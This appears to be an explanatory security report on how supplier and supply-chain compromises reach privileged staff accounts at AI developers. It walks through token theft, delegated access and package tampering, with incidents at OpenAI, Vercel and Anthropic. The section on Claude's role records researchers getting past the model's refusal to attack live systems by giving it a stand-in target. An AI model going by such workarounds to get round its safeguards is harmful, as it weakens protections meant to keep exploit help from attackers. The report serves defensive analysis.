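# Securing privileged staff accounts at AI developers against third-party and supply-chain compromise

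## What are privileged staff accounts, and how do outside services connect to them?

A privileged staff account at an AI developer is an employee's or contractor's account that can reach the company's models, the systems that train them, its internal code, or the systems that grant such access. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also rely on suppliers, which are outside parties that provide services, software, packages or staff. A developer's engineers may store code on one company's servers, chat on another's, and install free software that strangers maintain. Many of these suppliers connect to staff accounts, so an attacker who cannot get into the developer directly may breach a supplier first and use its connection to reach the developer. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise. The damage depends on which account the supplier connects to and what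 passes between the two when somebody logs in.

An account is a record. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, defines it as information about an enrolled person plus a list of the ways that person can prove who they are, such as a password or a security key. The record is valuable to a thief mainly because of the permissions that other systems attach to it, which can change from one day to the next.

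### Which accounts count as privileged

Developers guard access to model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, more closely than any other permission. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security measures the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model, explains that a thief with the weights can run the model on outside machines, beyond the developer's monitoring and safeguards. Researchers who train and test models are the obvious holders of this access, but Anthropic's category of "sophisticated insider" includes people with standing access to systems that process weights and people who can request access for a limited time. It makes sense to include both groups when considering which accounts an outsider might take over, because an account without access to weights may be one approved request away from it, and a list of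 current access holders would omit that account.

Infrastructure administrators run the machines that train models and the storage that holds their weights, so their accounts can often access weights that the administrators have no reason to look at. Identity administrators may have no access to models, but they decide who belongs to which group, register new phones and keys, and reset lost logins, so anyone who controls one of these accounts can give another account access that it lacks.

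The risk from an engineer's account on the main code repository depends on whether it can change code or only read it. A read-only account can expose training methods and unreleased products. An account that can change code could also alter what the training systems run. Anthropic requires cryptographic signatures on changes to the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure, and extra review of some of those changes. Contractors' access depends on their job. A contract engineer may have the same rights as an employed engineer, while a contractor who rates chatbot answers may see almost nothing.

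It isn't obvious which accounts should count as privileged. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report that drew on two people familiar with the incident, the intruder did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its AI. An account that can only read staff chat falls outside the definition above, but it can still expose a fair amount of the information that securing privileged accounts is meant to protect.

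Other accounts look ordinary but are privileged because of the services connected to them. An employee's ChatGPT account, for example, is the same product that the public uses. In July 2026, security researchers got from OpenAI's public forum into its private code through staff accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding agent, that were linked to the code host GitHub. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reported this based on the researchers' own description. A list of privileged accounts based on job title would have missed the ChatGPT accounts.

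AI agents make this more common. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, pieced together a generic AI developer from public documents and concentrated on the case where AI systems can write to the developer's code and infrastructure. An employee who directs such an agent can, in effect, reach whatever the agent can reach. The same exercise suggests why outsiders cannot count a developer's privileged accounts. The public documents describe access controls in some detail, but Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named in them as responsible for the policy on who gets access. (They allow that such a person may well exist inside the company.)

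### One working day of logins

Suppose an infrastructure engineer starts at nine by opening the company's issue tracker, a website that another firm runs. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft NIST guide for US agencies and their cloud providers, set out a typical login in six steps. For the engineer they look like this:

1. The engineer's browser requests a page from the tracker.
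2. The tracker keeps no password for the engineer. It redirects the browser to the developer's identity provider, the system that checks who a user is and vouches for that user to other services. The tracker is a relying service, meaning that it accepts the identity provider's word instead of running its own login.
3. The identity provider looks up how much proof the tracker requires and prompts the engineer for it.
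4. The engineer logs in. The identity provider issues a token, a piece of data that proves the login, and signs it digitally with a secret key.
5. The browser passes the token to the tracker, which checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token is meant for the tracker at all, and then looks up what this engineer may see.
6. The page opens.

With multi-factor login, the engineer must give at least two different kinds of proof in step four, typically something they know, like a password, and something they have, like a phone or a hardware security key (a device that works only for the genuine site). A thief who has bought or guessed the password can't get a token with it alone. Step five stays the same, because the tracker receives a token and never checks the phone or key.

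At half past nine the engineer opens the code host. The browser goes back to the identity provider, but this time no prompt appears because the provider still has a session with that browser. The provider issues a new token for the code host, and the page loads. Using one login at the identity provider to open many services is called single sign-on. A session is the period after login during which a service keeps accepting a token without another login. NIST defines it as lasting from the login until some event ends it. During a session, the browser sends a secret with every request, usually a small file called a cookie. This secret is also a kind of token, so by mid-morning the laptop holds one for the identity provider and at least one more for each service the engineer has opened.

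Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do with a copy, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that tokens that prove identity or give access to a service last no more than an hour. To spare the engineer from logging in again each time, the engineer's software may also receive a refresh token, which is used only to obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire. Refresh tokens can last much longer, so they are often more useful to a thief. Sessions do not necessarily end when the engineer shuts the laptop, and many run until they expire.

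In some systems, a service like the tracker checks with the identity provider each time, and a central server keeps the state of every session. Large cloud services mostly put everything the relying service needs into the signed token instead, which is faster and works between companies. The drawback is that a company can't cut somebody off in one step. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe shutting off all of one user's access tokens in such a system as extremely complicated, and perhaps technically impossible.

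### Permission to act and proof of identity

Most of this traffic relies on two standards that people often confuse. OAuth deals with permission. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she would have to give the printing service her password. The service would have to store the password and could do anything on the site that she can. She could shut it out only by changing the password, which would also shut out every other application that used it. With OAuth, she logs in at a server the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The printing service gets an access token that covers her photos for a limited time. Security people call this delegated access.

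OpenID Connect deals with identity. Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2*, describe it as a simple layer on top of OAuth that lets an application verify who the user is, relying on a login that took place somewhere else. The printing service in Hardt's example doesn't need to know who the woman is in order to print her photos. An issue tracker does need to know which engineer has arrived, and OpenID Connect is one of the standard ways to find out. (An older standard, SAML, does a similar job for web applications.)

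Sign-in and permission requests often appear on neighbouring screens. OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*, a help page for people who use their ChatGPT account to log in to other companies' products, describes how users first review the identity information the other company will receive, then separately approve any further permissions. A user who clicks quickly through both screens has told the company who they are and may also have allowed its software to act for them later, when they are not there.

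An attacker who steals a permission can reach only what that permission covers, which may be a folder of photos or every private repository that an engineer can open. Impersonating the engineer at the identity provider potentially gives the attacker access to every service behind single sign-on.

### Four ways a supplier touches a staff account

The issue tracker is an example of the most familiar connection, in which a supplier accepts the developer's logins. A real case is OpenAI's community forum, which runs on software from an outside company, Discourse. *OIDC Error for OpenAI Discourse forum*, a thread on Discourse's support site, records a user's failed attempt to log in to the forum through "oidc", the usual abbreviation of OpenID Connect. Such a supplier never receives anyone's password, but it does receive tokens and keep sessions, some of which may belong to staff.

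The next type of connection is delegated access. For example, a researcher might let a scheduling app read and edit a work calendar. To keep working overnight, the app needs a refresh token or something equivalent, which the supplier has to store. A popular app may hold these tokens for thousands of customers, so a single breach of the supplier can give an attacker access to calendars at many unrelated companies. Hardt's design is still much better than handing over passwords, because the researcher's other accounts stay protected. Calendars are fairly harmless, but the same mechanism lets a coding assistant read private repositories.

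A supplier's code can also expose an account, even if the supplier has no login, because the code runs on staff machines. For example, when an engineer installs a free charting package, the other packages it needs are installed too. Unless something confines it, all of that code runs with the engineer's permissions and can read many of the files the engineer can, including stored tokens. Anthropic counts tampered software libraries and development tools among the main ways attackers might first get in, and its countermeasures include scanning packages and limiting which programs can run on company devices.

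Some suppliers' employees also hold accounts. For example, when an engineer loses a phone and calls the help desk, a technician employed by an outside firm may check a few details and register a new phone. That technician's account has some of the powers of an identity administrator, even though the technician works for another company. Anthropic says that partners who run its models in their own environments must match its security controls, including multi-factor login and protection against insiders.

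Suppliers often connect to a developer in more than one way. A code host may accept the developer's logins, hold delegated access to the developer's chat system and supply a desktop program that engineers install. A developer that asks only about the login will miss the other two connections.

### Why a breached supplier can bypass the login

The identity provider checks passwords, phones and hardware keys before it issues a token. After that, services accept the token instead. NIST uses the term bearer assertion for a proof of login that works for whoever presents it, and ordinary tokens work the same way. An attacker inside the tracker's servers can therefore copy the engineer's session token and use it until it expires, without needing the password or second factor. Some methods tie a token to one device so that a copy fails elsewhere, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid want companies to use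 them where they can.

An attacker who exploits delegated access may not need to log in at all. For example, if a researcher approved a scheduling app months ago, the app's refresh token can keep working without the researcher present. Malicious code on an engineer's laptop can also copy tokens once the engineer has logged in. Help desk access is different because an attacker would normally have to get past the login on a technician's account or trick the technician. The attacker could then replace another person's second factor.

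Attackers have also forged their own tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe two cases, neither of them at an AI developer. In the SolarWinds compromise, which came to light in December 2020, attackers delivered malicious code to thousands of organisations through a software supplier. They then took over administrator accounts on the victims' own identity systems, stole the material used to sign proofs of login, and forged proofs that relying services accepted as genuine. The forged proofs let them skip the login step, so multi-factor login did not stop them. In the other case, foreign attackers used a cloud provider's stolen signing key. The key should have worked only for the provider's commercial services, but faulty checks let tokens signed with it open government mailboxes as well. The attackers took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency without needing an administrator's account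 there or anybody's password.

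## How did a flaw in a public forum lead to OpenAI's internal code?

On 25 July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron took control of OpenAI's public help forum. Later that day they used it to get into employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through one of those accounts they opened a pull request (a proposal to change code) in OpenAI's main internal repository. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini described the attack in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), published in September under their online names, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob. OpenAI has confirmed that it fixed a flaw, paid for the report and asked Hacktron to remove the link to the pull request. This suggests that the main events happened as described, although Hacktron sells security testing and so gains from a dramatic story.

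### From a picture to the forum

The first weakness was in libheif, a free software library that decodes HEIF pictures, the format iPhones use by default. A malformed picture could corrupt the memory of the program reading it and let an attacker run commands on the machine running that program. The library's developers changed the faulty code in 2025 but did not describe the change as a security fix. Debian, the operating system that Discourse's forum software runs on, tends to keep an older version of each package and copy important fixes into it, but it had not copied this one. ENTER.CO's *Hackeo a OpenAI* reports Hacktron's view that the lack of a security label may be part of the reason.

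So the library's developers could have broken the chain by labelling the fix, or Debian by copying it. OpenAI probably had no contract with either, and a list of its suppliers might well have included Discourse but not them.

Discourse was partly responsible. Its usual tool for checking uploaded pictures could not read HEIF files, so it passed them to ImageMagick, a general image converter, which called libheif. ImageMagick was only the route to the flaw, as TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) points out. Discourse could have refused the format or run the converter in a sandbox, which is meant to keep a hijacked program away from the rest of the server. It added a sandbox within two days of Hacktron's report. Discourse's security advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10, according to *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026), a blog post that criticises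 OpenAI's security.

OpenAI could do little about the library, because Discourse hosted the forum and had to install the update. (Discourse has since patched the forums it hosts. Organisations that run their own copy have to rebuild it, because an update through the web interface may leave the old library in place.) But OpenAI controlled how people logged in. It let customers and staff log in to a supplier's website with their OpenAI accounts, and that decision determined how much an attacker could gain by taking over the forum.

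### From the forum to employees' accounts

An attacker who takes over a forum normally gets the forum's data and perhaps its members' forum accounts. Hacktron got much more because the forum relied on OpenAI's identity provider to sign members in. A flaw in that arrangement meant that anyone who controlled the forum could also take over its members' ChatGPT and Codex accounts, including those of members who worked for OpenAI.

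Published accounts disagree about where the flaw was. Tom's Hardware says the forum's authentication failed to keep user sessions separate from other OpenAI services, and that the researchers took session tokens from the forum's database. rootxharsh and colleagues place the fault in OpenAI's identity infrastructure. Trent reports their view that any other service using the same sign-in, whether OpenAI or a supplier ran it, would have given an attacker the same result.

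Hacktron's version fits the repairs better because OpenAI changed the logins, while Discourse's advisory dealt with image uploads. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*, said the company had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and revoked the affected tokens and sessions. A token issued for the forum could therefore presumably do more than log someone in to it. OpenAI also had to revoke the old tokens because narrowing the permissions on new ones would not affect copies an intruder already held.

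The exact defect does not seem to be public. Pusateri's statement leaves out which permissions the tokens had, how long they had those permissions and whether anyone else had found the same path. It's also unclear who was exposed. Hacktron refers to anyone "logging into" the forum, but Trent says the attack needed no action from people who had already signed in. If Trent is right, an employee who had asked one question on the forum months earlier may have been at risk.

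OpenAI was responsible for this weakness, and two measures could have broken the chain at this step. One is audience restriction, which requires every other service to refuse a token issued for the forum. The other is separate identities for staff. A later section discusses both.

### From an account to the repository

One of the employees had connected Codex to the company's GitHub organisation. This gave Codex delegated access, so the researchers did not have to attack GitHub or ask the employee for anything. They told Codex to open a pull request, which it had permission to do.

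OpenAI was also responsible for this link, since it decided what staff could connect to their ChatGPT accounts. Excluding the main repository from the connection would have stopped the last step. Requiring the employee to verify their identity again before Codex could act in it would probably have stopped that step too. Either measure would have made Codex less convenient for the engineers who use it every day, which may be why companies often leave such connections broad.

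Hacktron chose the pull request because it would prove access without exposing anything sensitive. According to Trent, it proposed a change to a README, a file that describes a project. The researchers say they read no sensitive code, and ENTER.CO concludes that calling the episode a theft of private code would go beyond the evidence. Nobody has shown that the path led to model weights or to the systems that train models. The pull request shows that the account could submit a change, but not that OpenAI's reviewers would have accepted one.

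An intruder could potentially have reached other services through employees' accounts too. ENTER.CO lists Outlook, Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub among the services that people could link, and an intruder's access would have depended on which ones each employee had linked. Hacktron did not claim to have checked these connections, so the possible damage is uncertain. A malicious intruder would have read the code and messages, and might or might not have found passwords or keys there for other systems.

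### How long it took

| Date (times in UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 23 July | Hacktron starts examining how Discourse handles uploaded pictures |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 in the evening |
| 25 July, 05:00–06:00 | Hacktron takes control of the forum |
| 25 July, 08:00–10:00 | Hacktron reports the problem to OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws |
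| 25 July, 13:30–15:30 | Hacktron enters employee accounts, opens the pull request, adds this to its report and stops testing |
| 25 July, 22:49 | OpenAI confirms that it has fixed its side |
| 27 July | Discourse has a fix ready |
| 28 July | Discourse publishes its advisory |
| 1 September | OpenAI pays $6,500 |

Hacktron says it went from first look to repository access in under 72 hours, and that OpenAI's response took roughly 14 hours from the first report. That is a quick repair for a flaw in a login system, especially on a Saturday. But the employee accounts were compromised at least three and a half hours after Hacktron filed its report, so reporting the flaw was not enough to block the attack. An intruder who compromised the forum when Hacktron did would have had about 17 hours before the fix, even if someone else had reported the flaw that morning. Without a report, the intruder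 might have had much longer.

### What Claude did and what people did

Anthropic's Claude did much of the technical work on the image flaw. The researchers gave an older version, Claude Opus 4.8, a copy of Discourse's software and asked it to look for security problems in libheif, and it found that some fixes were missing. According to Trent, it could then write an attack that worked with a standard operating-system memory protection switched off, but in several sessions it could not write one that worked reliably against Discourse's real configuration.

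The researchers gave Opus 5 the same problem in a new session, and about three hours later they had a working attack. It was for a different type of processor from the one Discourse used, so they adapted it and were inside OpenAI's forum the next morning.

The difference between the two model versions is striking, but it comes from an informal comparison on one problem. The researchers may also have used what they learned from the failed sessions to set up the successful one. A second case makes the pattern more believable. Jaiswal's *Breaking into PostHog* describes an earlier break-in at an analytics company, also through a known flaw in outdated software. Opus 4.6 produced an attack that worked in the laboratory but stalled against the live system, and Opus 4.8 completed the attack with a good deal of help. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 5 was also substantially stronger than Opus 4.8,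 with some of the largest gains in agentic coding tasks.

Hacktron did not use Anthropic's Mythos models, which were better at this kind of work than either version of Opus. Anthropic had described Opus 4.8 as substantially behind Mythos Preview, a restricted model, in cyber capabilities. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws but remained well behind it at turning them into working attacks.

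People did the rest of the work, including choosing OpenAI as a target, working out where uploaded pictures went, and building the system on which Claude tested its attempts. They also found the sign-in flaw, which mattered more than the image flaw. According to Tom's Hardware, people uploaded the picture and carried out every later step. The AI model therefore did one hard part of an attack that experts had planned, but it didn't break into the company by itself.

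It is less clear how easily somebody else could have got the same help. SecurityWeek reports that Opus 5 blocks requests to write exploits (working attacks on a flaw). According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers used a version with some of these restrictions relaxed for authorised security work. Trent adds that the model still refused to attack live systems, so the researchers gave it a stand-in target. An ordinary subscriber would probably have run into more refusals. However, developers can't enforce such refusals on open-weight models, because anyone can download these and run them on their own machines. Jaiswal tried several on the PostHog flaw, and none completed the attack. Based on how far the two best got, he put them about four months behind the leading models.

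### The wider HEIF Heist campaign

The forum was the start of Hacktron's longer project, HEIF Heist. Over several months, the team looked for other products that decode pictures with libheif and found the library in products including Slack, Meta products, GitHub Enterprise and several popular tools for building websites. Many developers had never chosen to use it. ITmedia's *画像を処理するだけで侵入される？* explains that libheif can come with an operating system package or a ready-made software image, and that the flaws affected several series of its versions. Hacktron recommends updating the library, switching off image formats that a service does not need and isolating image-processing software.

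Public advisories for other software support the claim that the problem was widespread. Docker's *GHSA-rgj7-g3m4-5g8c* covers sharp, a package that many websites use to resize pictures, and traces several flaws in it, two of them critical, to libheif. Averlon's *GHSA-26w7-cxv4-gfx2* covers Astro, a website builder that uses sharp, and rates the severity of its libheif flaw at 9.8. These flaws may not include the one Hacktron used against the forum.

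Hacktron says the whole campaign cost less than $3,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Going from a first look at a target to running commands on its server took about one to three days. The $3,000 excludes the wages of three expert researchers, which must have been far higher. Even so, a criminal group that already has such people could afford to try many targets.

The team sent thousands of malformed pictures and crashed image processors, but Trent reports that, according to Hacktron, only the shopping platform Shopify detected anything. If so, neither OpenAI nor Discourse noticed the attack on the forum before the report arrived.

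### Patching, identity or cheaper exploits

The fix had existed since the previous year, and installing it would have stopped this attack at the first step. Hacktron would then have needed another way in, and the team had already found Discourse's own code a difficult target. But responsibility for installing the fix was unclear. Debian had no clear signal that the change mattered for security, Discourse relied on Debian, and OpenAI relied on Discourse. If a developer relies on its suppliers to catch every security fix that isn't labelled as one, some will be missed.

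Trent puts most of the blame on the sign-in system. Public forums get hacked, and a company can plan for that by ensuring that a forum login gives no access to anything else. Two facts support this view. Updating libheif would have left the sign-in flaw open to the next attacker who took over any service on the same login. OpenAI could also repair the flaw within a day, without waiting for a supplier. The main reason for caution is that the details are unpublished, so outsiders cannot judge whether the flaw was an obvious oversight or a subtle mistake that a competent review could have missed.

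Jaiswal argues that companies used to survive slow patching because turning a known flaw into a reliable attack took rare skills, which gave them time to update. The libheif case seems a fairly good example of how this has changed. The missing fix had been public for months, and an attack became practical within hours of a new model's release. However, easier exploitation only explains how Hacktron got into the forum, not why the forum led to private code.

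Identity design therefore explains more of the damage than the other two. It also becomes more urgent as flaws get easier to exploit, because a developer has to expect its suppliers to be breached more often, including through flaws that attackers would once have found too much trouble to use.

### OpenAI's response

The $6,500 reward drew nearly as much comment as the break-in. OpenAI had offered up to $100,000 for exceptional findings since March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). Jaiswal had earned $115,000 for earlier findings on Meta's servers and $50,000 for earlier findings on Apple's. Trent contrasts the reward with what a hostile buyer might have paid for the same access.

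OpenAI said that its bounty programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum, and that the award was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, not for what the researchers had done to Discourse. Tom's Hardware is therefore only partly right to describe the team as working under the programme. The exclusion explains why OpenAI paid nothing for the image flaw. It does less to explain the small award for the sign-in flaw, which was OpenAI's own and exposed employees' accounts. It is also hard to see how the researchers could have demonstrated that flaw without first controlling a service that accepted OpenAI logins. Whether bounties should cover suppliers is discussed in the section on vendor review.

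In November OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. It also formed a partnership with Hacktron, whose researchers had carried out the break-in. The partnership was announced on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Zhang, Hacktron's chief executive, says that its researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers, get broader access to OpenAI's frontier models and prioritize the points where OpenAI's systems connect to outside services.

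## By what other routes have suppliers exposed AI developers?

Hacktron got from a forum to OpenAI's code because the forum accepted OpenAI logins. Suppliers have exposed AI developers in several other ways, and the damage has depended mainly on what the attacker could take from the supplier, such as an app's permissions, control of a software package, a way into business software, a contractor's access or a list of customers. Nearly all the public details come from the breached companies or from security firms, and the breached companies have often described what they lost more precisely than how it happened.

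### An app's permissions

In early 2026 an intruder used access to Context.ai, a small AI company, to get into the internal systems of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses. This was possible because a Vercel employee had connected a Context.ai product to their work Google account and given it broad permissions.

The corrected version of Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) gives a detailed timeline. In about February, malware that steals saved logins infected a Context.ai employee's computer. In March, the attacker got into Context.ai's cloud servers and copied tokens that let the company's product act on its users' behalf. One of these tokens opened a Vercel employee's Google account. Trend Micro sells security software, and its first version said the intrusion lasted 22 months instead of about two.

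According to Vercel's security bulletin (Vercel, 2026), the attacker used the Google account to take over the employee's Vercel account, then moved into an internal environment and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that an application loads when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys for other services. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it later. The attacker got only unmarked variables, but Trend Micro points out that variables were unmarked by default, so customers who had never considered the setting were exposed.

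Vercel also publishes software packages that many websites use, and tampering with those could have done far more harm. Vercel checked the packages with GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies and found no sign of tampering.

It is less clear how the companies detected the breach. Context.ai blocked the intruder from its cloud servers in March, but according to The Hacker News (2026), which quotes the company's bulletin, it learned only later that tokens had probably been stolen too. Vercel disclosed the breach on 19 April and has not explained what alerted it. One of its customers says that OpenAI sent a warning on 10 April about a leaked key that had existed only at Vercel. If that is right, at least one stolen key was circulating nine days before Vercel's disclosure. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew.

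Context.ai also said that Vercel was not its customer. The employee had apparently signed up for a consumer product, so Context.ai would not have been on a list of Vercel's contracts. Nobody at Vercel would have had an obvious reason to check Context.ai's security.

Vercel does not develop frontier models, but the first half of this attack did not depend on what Vercel sells. Engineers at AI developers also have work accounts with email, documents and calendars, and they are probably keener than most people to try new AI tools. Vercel says the breach of Context.ai's app may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. It is less clear whether the second half would work at an AI developer, because the exact step from the Google account to Vercel's internal systems is undisclosed, as Trend Micro notes. The attacker might have used single sign-on, another connected app or a password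 in an email, and a given developer may have closed some of these routes. A developer that lets staff connect only approved apps would have stopped the attack before that step.

Attackers had already used the same method on a much larger scale in August 2025. They stole tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat product for sales teams, and used them to copy data that hundreds of Drift's customers kept in Salesforce, a service for managing customer records. The victims included security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. These companies had connected Drift deliberately, so the problem isn't limited to employees who sign up for tools on their own.

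Both thefts were hard for the victims to detect. Trend Micro explains that a stolen app token keeps working after the user changes their password, and that the thief's activity looks like the app's normal activity. Companies also rarely review an app's permissions once someone has approved them.

### Control of a software package

OpenAI ran malicious code from two free software packages in the spring of 2026. In the first case, the code did not reach any employee's computer.

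On 31 March, attackers took over the account of a person who maintains Axios, a package that programs use to send requests over the web. They published two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to control the machine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers attribute the attack to a North Korean group. The bad versions were available for about three hours, according to CPO Magazine, but one of OpenAI's automated jobs downloaded Axios during that time and ran it.

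The job was part of the process that signs OpenAI's Mac applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job had access to a certificate that Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. A thief could have used it to make a malicious program look like ChatGPT or Codex. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to get the certificate, partly because of when the certificate was loaded into the job and when the malware ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users until 8 May to update their applications. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or its other systems.

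OpenAI attributed the incident to its own mistake. The job used a label that can move to a newer version of an outside component, instead of naming one exact version, and it had no waiting period before accepting new packages. (The section on vendor review discusses both measures.) The job would not have appeared on a list of staff accounts, but it had access that very few employees should have, and it installed outside code without anyone watching.

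In May, malware did reach employees through TanStack, a family of free packages for building web applications. Attackers had slipped it into the packages as part of a wider campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the malware affected two employees' devices, and that there was unauthorised access to some of the internal code repositories those employees could open. According to OpenAI, the malware took a limited number of credentials from those repositories but no other information or code, and nobody appears to have used the credentials.

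This incident comes closest of any in this section to the takeover of a privileged staff account at a model developer. The two employees had access to internal code, and the malware used that access. OpenAI doesn't say how the malware got from the devices to the repositories, how many credentials it took or what those credentials gave access to. An outside forensics firm helped with the investigation, but OpenAI doesn't name it, so the company is the only source for how little was lost.

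The affected repositories also held certificates for signing OpenAI's products on Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. This design was as much a problem as the malware, because anyone given access to work on the code may also have been able to sign software as OpenAI, which very few engineers need to do. OpenAI isolated the devices, ended sessions, changed every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It then replaced its certificates for the second time in about a month, with a deadline of 12 June for Mac users.

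After the Axios compromise, OpenAI began rolling out package settings that would have blocked the TanStack malware, but the two affected devices did not have them yet. OpenAI published its account of Axios on 10 April and its account of TanStack on 13 May, so the rollout had been under way for perhaps a month. Companies normally introduce such changes gradually, because a bad setting could stop many engineers from working, but a company might reasonably start with the people who can open repositories containing signing certificates.

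### Business software

In October 2026, a security startup called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, had founded the startup a few months earlier. The Washington Post broke the story on 26 October after seeing Cathedral's report.

Cathedral was taking part in an Anthropic programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. According to Anthropic, the researchers first spent several days trying and failing to break the company's own software. They then turned to products that Anthropic buys for sales and administration, which thousands of other companies also use. Cathedral says its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find flaws in these products and use them to gain access to Anthropic's internal data. It says the data the agents could reach included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages,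 some of them about Anthropic's most advanced models.

Anthropic confirms the intrusion but describes it as smaller. In the statement quoted in TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, it says Cathedral reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to a minimum, in line with normal practice.

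These two accounts can both be true. Human resources systems typically hold salary data, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have denied Cathedral's list. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes only that the company did not confirm it. The Slack messages matter most, because messages about Anthropic's advanced models could be as revealing as the staff forum that an intruder read at OpenAI in 2023. No public source shows how many of these messages Cathedral read.

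Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Infobae points out that Cathedral sells AI-based security to companies and the US government, has raised $160 million, and that the story is excellent advertising for it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI startup Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings at the Post's request, so his opinion is the nearest to an independent one. According to summaries in Infobae and Inc. Russia, he thought that Cathedral had found something serious, that connecting outside applications to company systems is a huge problem for every business, and that Anthropic could have handled its suppliers much better. Because he was looking at Cathedral's evidence, he could probably judge the route in better than the amount of data exposed. His comment about connected applications suggests that the agents may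 have used those connections rather than only reading what each product stored. Neither company has said so, and the suppliers remain unnamed.

Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. *앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출* (서 and 최, 2026), published by the Korean outlet iNews24, cites Anthropic as saying that the intrusion occurred on 8 October and that the company discovered it on 10 October. "The same day" therefore means the day of discovery, and the agents, which had needed half a day to find their way in, may have had up to two days before then.

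According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic then switched off the affected services and turned them back on only after the suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. That is a fairly strong response, since a sales team can't do much without its software. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, quoted by TechRadar, also wants an independent check that the attack paths are closed. Ridge Security is itself in the security business, but his point is fair because the suppliers had missed these flaws before.

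The exposed records included names, email addresses, account and organisation numbers, subscription level and spending for more than 100 Korean corporate accounts. *앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고* (서 and 최, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Korea's privacy regulator 21 days after discovering the intrusion and told customers after 28 days. The regulator opened a formal investigation on 10 November. Cathedral has promised in writing to delete the data. *앤스로픽 클로드, 국내 기업 계정 100여개 정보 유출* (김) reports that Anthropic says it still needs to improve how it monitors third-party software.

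### A contractor's access

In April 2026 a small group of people gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The group could send requests to the model, as approved users could, but did not have a copy of its weights.

*How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, gives the best-known account of how this happened. In this account, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting software to AI models, and another group used the tampered tool to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The data stolen from Mercor revealed how Anthropic named and organised its files. Somebody used this to guess the web address of Mythos Preview, and a worker at one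 of Anthropic's contractors, who already had some access to Anthropic's services, got in and shared the model with others. These users reportedly gave it only harmless tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attention.

Anthropic has confirmed much less than this. Its April statement, as summarised in Breached.company's *Mythos Inside*, says it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity had gone any further. Fortune (2026) also attributes the access partly to an insider. The involvement of a supplier and an insider is therefore reasonably well supported, but the link to Mercor and LiteLLM rests on press reports that Anthropic's statement neither confirms nor denies.

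The group plausibly learned something useful from Mercor, but it didn't necessarily need to, because a contractor who worked with Anthropic's systems every day might already have known the company's naming habits. Knowing the model's address also shouldn't have been enough, since a restricted model should be available only to people who have logged in with the right permission. The contractor's existing access probably mattered more than anything the group learned from Mercor.

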